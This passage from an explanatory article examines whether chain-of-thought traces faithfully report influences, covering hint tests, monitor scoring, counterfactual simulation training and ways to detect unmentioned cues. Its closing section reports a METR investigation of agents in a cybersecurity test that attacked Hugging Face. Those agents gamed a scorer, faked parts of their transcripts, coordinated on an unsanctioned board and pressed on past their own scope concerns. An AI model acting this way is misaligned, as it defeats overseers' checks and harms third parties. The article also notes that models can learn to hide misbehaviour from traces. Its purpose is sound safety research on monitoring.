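In nearly all of the disagreements about the professor, the keyword rules count an acknowledgement and Sonnet does not, which suggests that the two classifiers were measuring different things. Young gives the example of a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry, and then "also" arrives at B. The keyword rules count this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because it requires a sign that the opinion was a reason for the answer and it classifies the analysis as independent.

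The panel had the same instructions as Sonnet. For this hint, the panel made little difference because the keyword rules had already passed 96.8% of the traces, and the panel judged only the rest.

Both readings are defensible, as Young says, but they suit different purposes. A mention is enough to alert a human reviewer that a professor's opinion was present, but it can mislead when the aim is to measure faithfulness. In this example, the answer moved to B when the professor's opinion appeared, so a trace that mentions the opinion but presents B as an independent conclusion probably misreports what happened.

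Taken together, the two classifiers support a more specific finding than either does alone. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but in about 43% of cases Sonnet didn't find that the trace treated the opinion as a reason. A single percentage hides this. It would be better to give each trace one of three labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| No mention | "The reaction is exothermic, so B." |
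| Mention without reliance | "The professor suggests B. My own analysis also gives B." |
| Stated reliance | "I would have chosen C, but I'll defer to the professor." |

People should label a few hundred cases first. Young had no human labels, so the study can show that the classifiers disagree but not which is right. Sonnet can also be too lenient. In one case, a trace described option D as consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet counted this as acknowledging the metadata hint, though the phrase could easily have meant something else.

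The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or about 1,000 tokens. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B had 3,818 tokens, so the panel would have missed any acknowledgement in the later part of a trace that long.

### Why an omission may matter less than it seems

It is tempting to conclude from these rates that traces are useless as evidence. That doesn't follow, for several reasons.

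An omitted influence doesn't make the written steps false. If a friend's remark prompted step 4 of the constructed trace, the trace is incomplete, but 30 - 25 + 3 is still 8 and the solution still depends on it. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava, who argued in 2025 that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

Hint tests also tend to use influences that a model can act on without written reasoning, such as by copying the letter B from the prompt. In the study by Emmons and colleagues, where the model needed the trace to do the task, monitors caught nearly everything. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that traces can be highly informative despite being "unfaithful" in the hint-test sense. However, the medical-diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues limits this argument, because traces that the model needed for the task still left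 out the influence of the patient's sex.

Researchers can also measure monitorability directly, by giving traces to a monitor and checking what it detects. Guan and colleagues did this across several model families in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and found that monitorability varied considerably.

A common score for such a monitor is the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Unlike simple accuracy, it gives a score of 0 to a monitor that always reports "no influence", however rarely cues change the answer.

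### Predicting behaviour on altered inputs

If a trace describes how a model reached its answer, it should help a reader predict what the model would do with a slightly different question. *Counterfactual simulation* tests this. A second model, the simulator, reads the original prompt, the trace and the answer, and then predicts the first model's answer to an altered prompt. The score for one case is

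1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise,

where g is the simulator, x is the original prompt, r is the trace, y is the answer, x′ is the altered prompt and y′ is the model's actual answer to it.

The simulator may predict accurately even without the trace, because it can guess the answer. A second simulator therefore makes the same prediction without seeing the trace, and the trace's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two. This contribution can be negative, because a trace can mislead the simulator. In the Countdown example, the altered prompt would be the puzzle without the friend's remark. The constructed trace reads as though the solver found the factor of 4 unaided, so the simulator would predict another success. If the model usually failed without the remark, the trace would have led the simulator to the wrong prediction.

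In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts used this score to train models. They planted cues in two-option questions and removed them to make the altered prompts. Whenever a trace led the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote the trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. They then trained the model towards the successful traces and away from the misleading ones. This trained the model only to report the cues, not to ignore them.

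With gpt-oss-120b, the monitor's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false positives. These recall figures imply a G-mean rise of nearly 60 points, which is outside the reported range, so they may come from a different set of runs. Simply asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well.

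The improvement carried over to cues that the model hadn't met in training, but only if they argued *for* an option. The researchers also tried cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect:

| Qwen3-235B on MMLU | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Cues for an option | 34% | 72% |
| Cues against an option | 53% | 57% |

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general alterations, such as changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance, but the gains were only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much without the trace, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative. On the other two, the trace contributed 1.5 points before training and 2.4 to 3 points afterwards. The altered questions were chosen because the model's behaviour on them was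 surprising, so these figures probably don't apply to typical questions.

The training seems to have taught the models to report one kind of influence, but not to describe their own reasoning in general. This is still useful if a monitor needs to catch that kind of influence. Training can also make traces less informative. If developers penalise a model for revealing misbehaviour in its trace, it may learn to leave out the evidence and keep misbehaving.

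One of the paper's examples shows how easy it is to confuse mentioning an opinion with relying on it. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. The trace before training mentions that the user thinks the answer is no but gives other reasons for that answer, though Hase and Potts write that it doesn't mention the user's opinion. The trace after training contains an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

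### When an unmentioned cue settles a debate

A trace can contain real objections on both sides of a question while something else decides the outcome. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's opinion in favour of B, and the model compares B with C for fifty steps before choosing B. An analyst labels twelve objections in the trace, and a second reader agrees with every label. All the labels could be correct even if the model would have chosen C without the professor's opinion. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a claim about an expert's view made one answer almost certain before the model began weighing arguments.

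An analyst can test for this by running the question 50 times each with no cue, with the professor favouring B, and with the professor favouring C. If the model chooses B in 25, 42 and 9 of those runs respectively, the professor's preference clearly influences the answer, whether or not the traces mention it.

The labels also let the analyst count the objections to each option in each version. If the model mostly objects to C when the professor favours B, and to B when the professor favours C, the cue is shaping the debate. Hase and Potts describe this pattern as a known problem, in which models interpret the evidence selectively to reach a seemingly predetermined conclusion. If the objections stay balanced while the answers shift, the cue is probably influencing the answers largely independently of the written arguments.

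Another test is to take a trace that was written with the professor's opinion in the prompt but does not mention the professor, delete the opinion from the prompt, and have the model answer from the end of the trace. If the model still chooses B, the written arguments are enough to produce that answer without the opinion. If it goes back to C, the opinion had to be in the prompt to influence the answer.

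### Inferring motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the flaws, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish, among other things, why the agents joined the attack.

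Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it.

For the motives, the analysis covered 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

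| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. The table can't establish this, because at least 86 of the agents had both of the first two motives. The conclusion rests more on a second classification, in which the model assigned each agent one primary motive. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR says these two motives are often hard to tell apart, and its investigators didn't have time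 to inspect the classifications carefully.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model analyzing the transcripts, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have detected lying.

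Some of the agents' actions support the conclusion about the scorer. Several agents set up scripts to send details of the scoring process to the message board after their own runs had ended. This didn't help their own results, and it makes little sense unless they wanted information about the scorer. Actions like these are stronger evidence of a motive than text alone.

The investigation lacked a test that changed the agents' situation. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, and the investigators couldn't query it. With access, they could have told new agents that the scorer checked only the flag, and observed whether those agents still joined an attack. Without such a test, the traces show only which reasons the agents wrote down, and hint tests show that a model can leave out a reason that influenced its answer.

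The same caution applies to METR's searches for reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, which found only rare and weak examples. METR doesn't rule out stronger ones. The agents wrote openly about cheating the scorer and faking parts of their transcripts, so they weren't keeping all misconduct out of their reasoning. METR isn't sure why they seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read that reasoning.

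In their traces, many agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher through a hacked account, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. But METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. For example, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and carried on.
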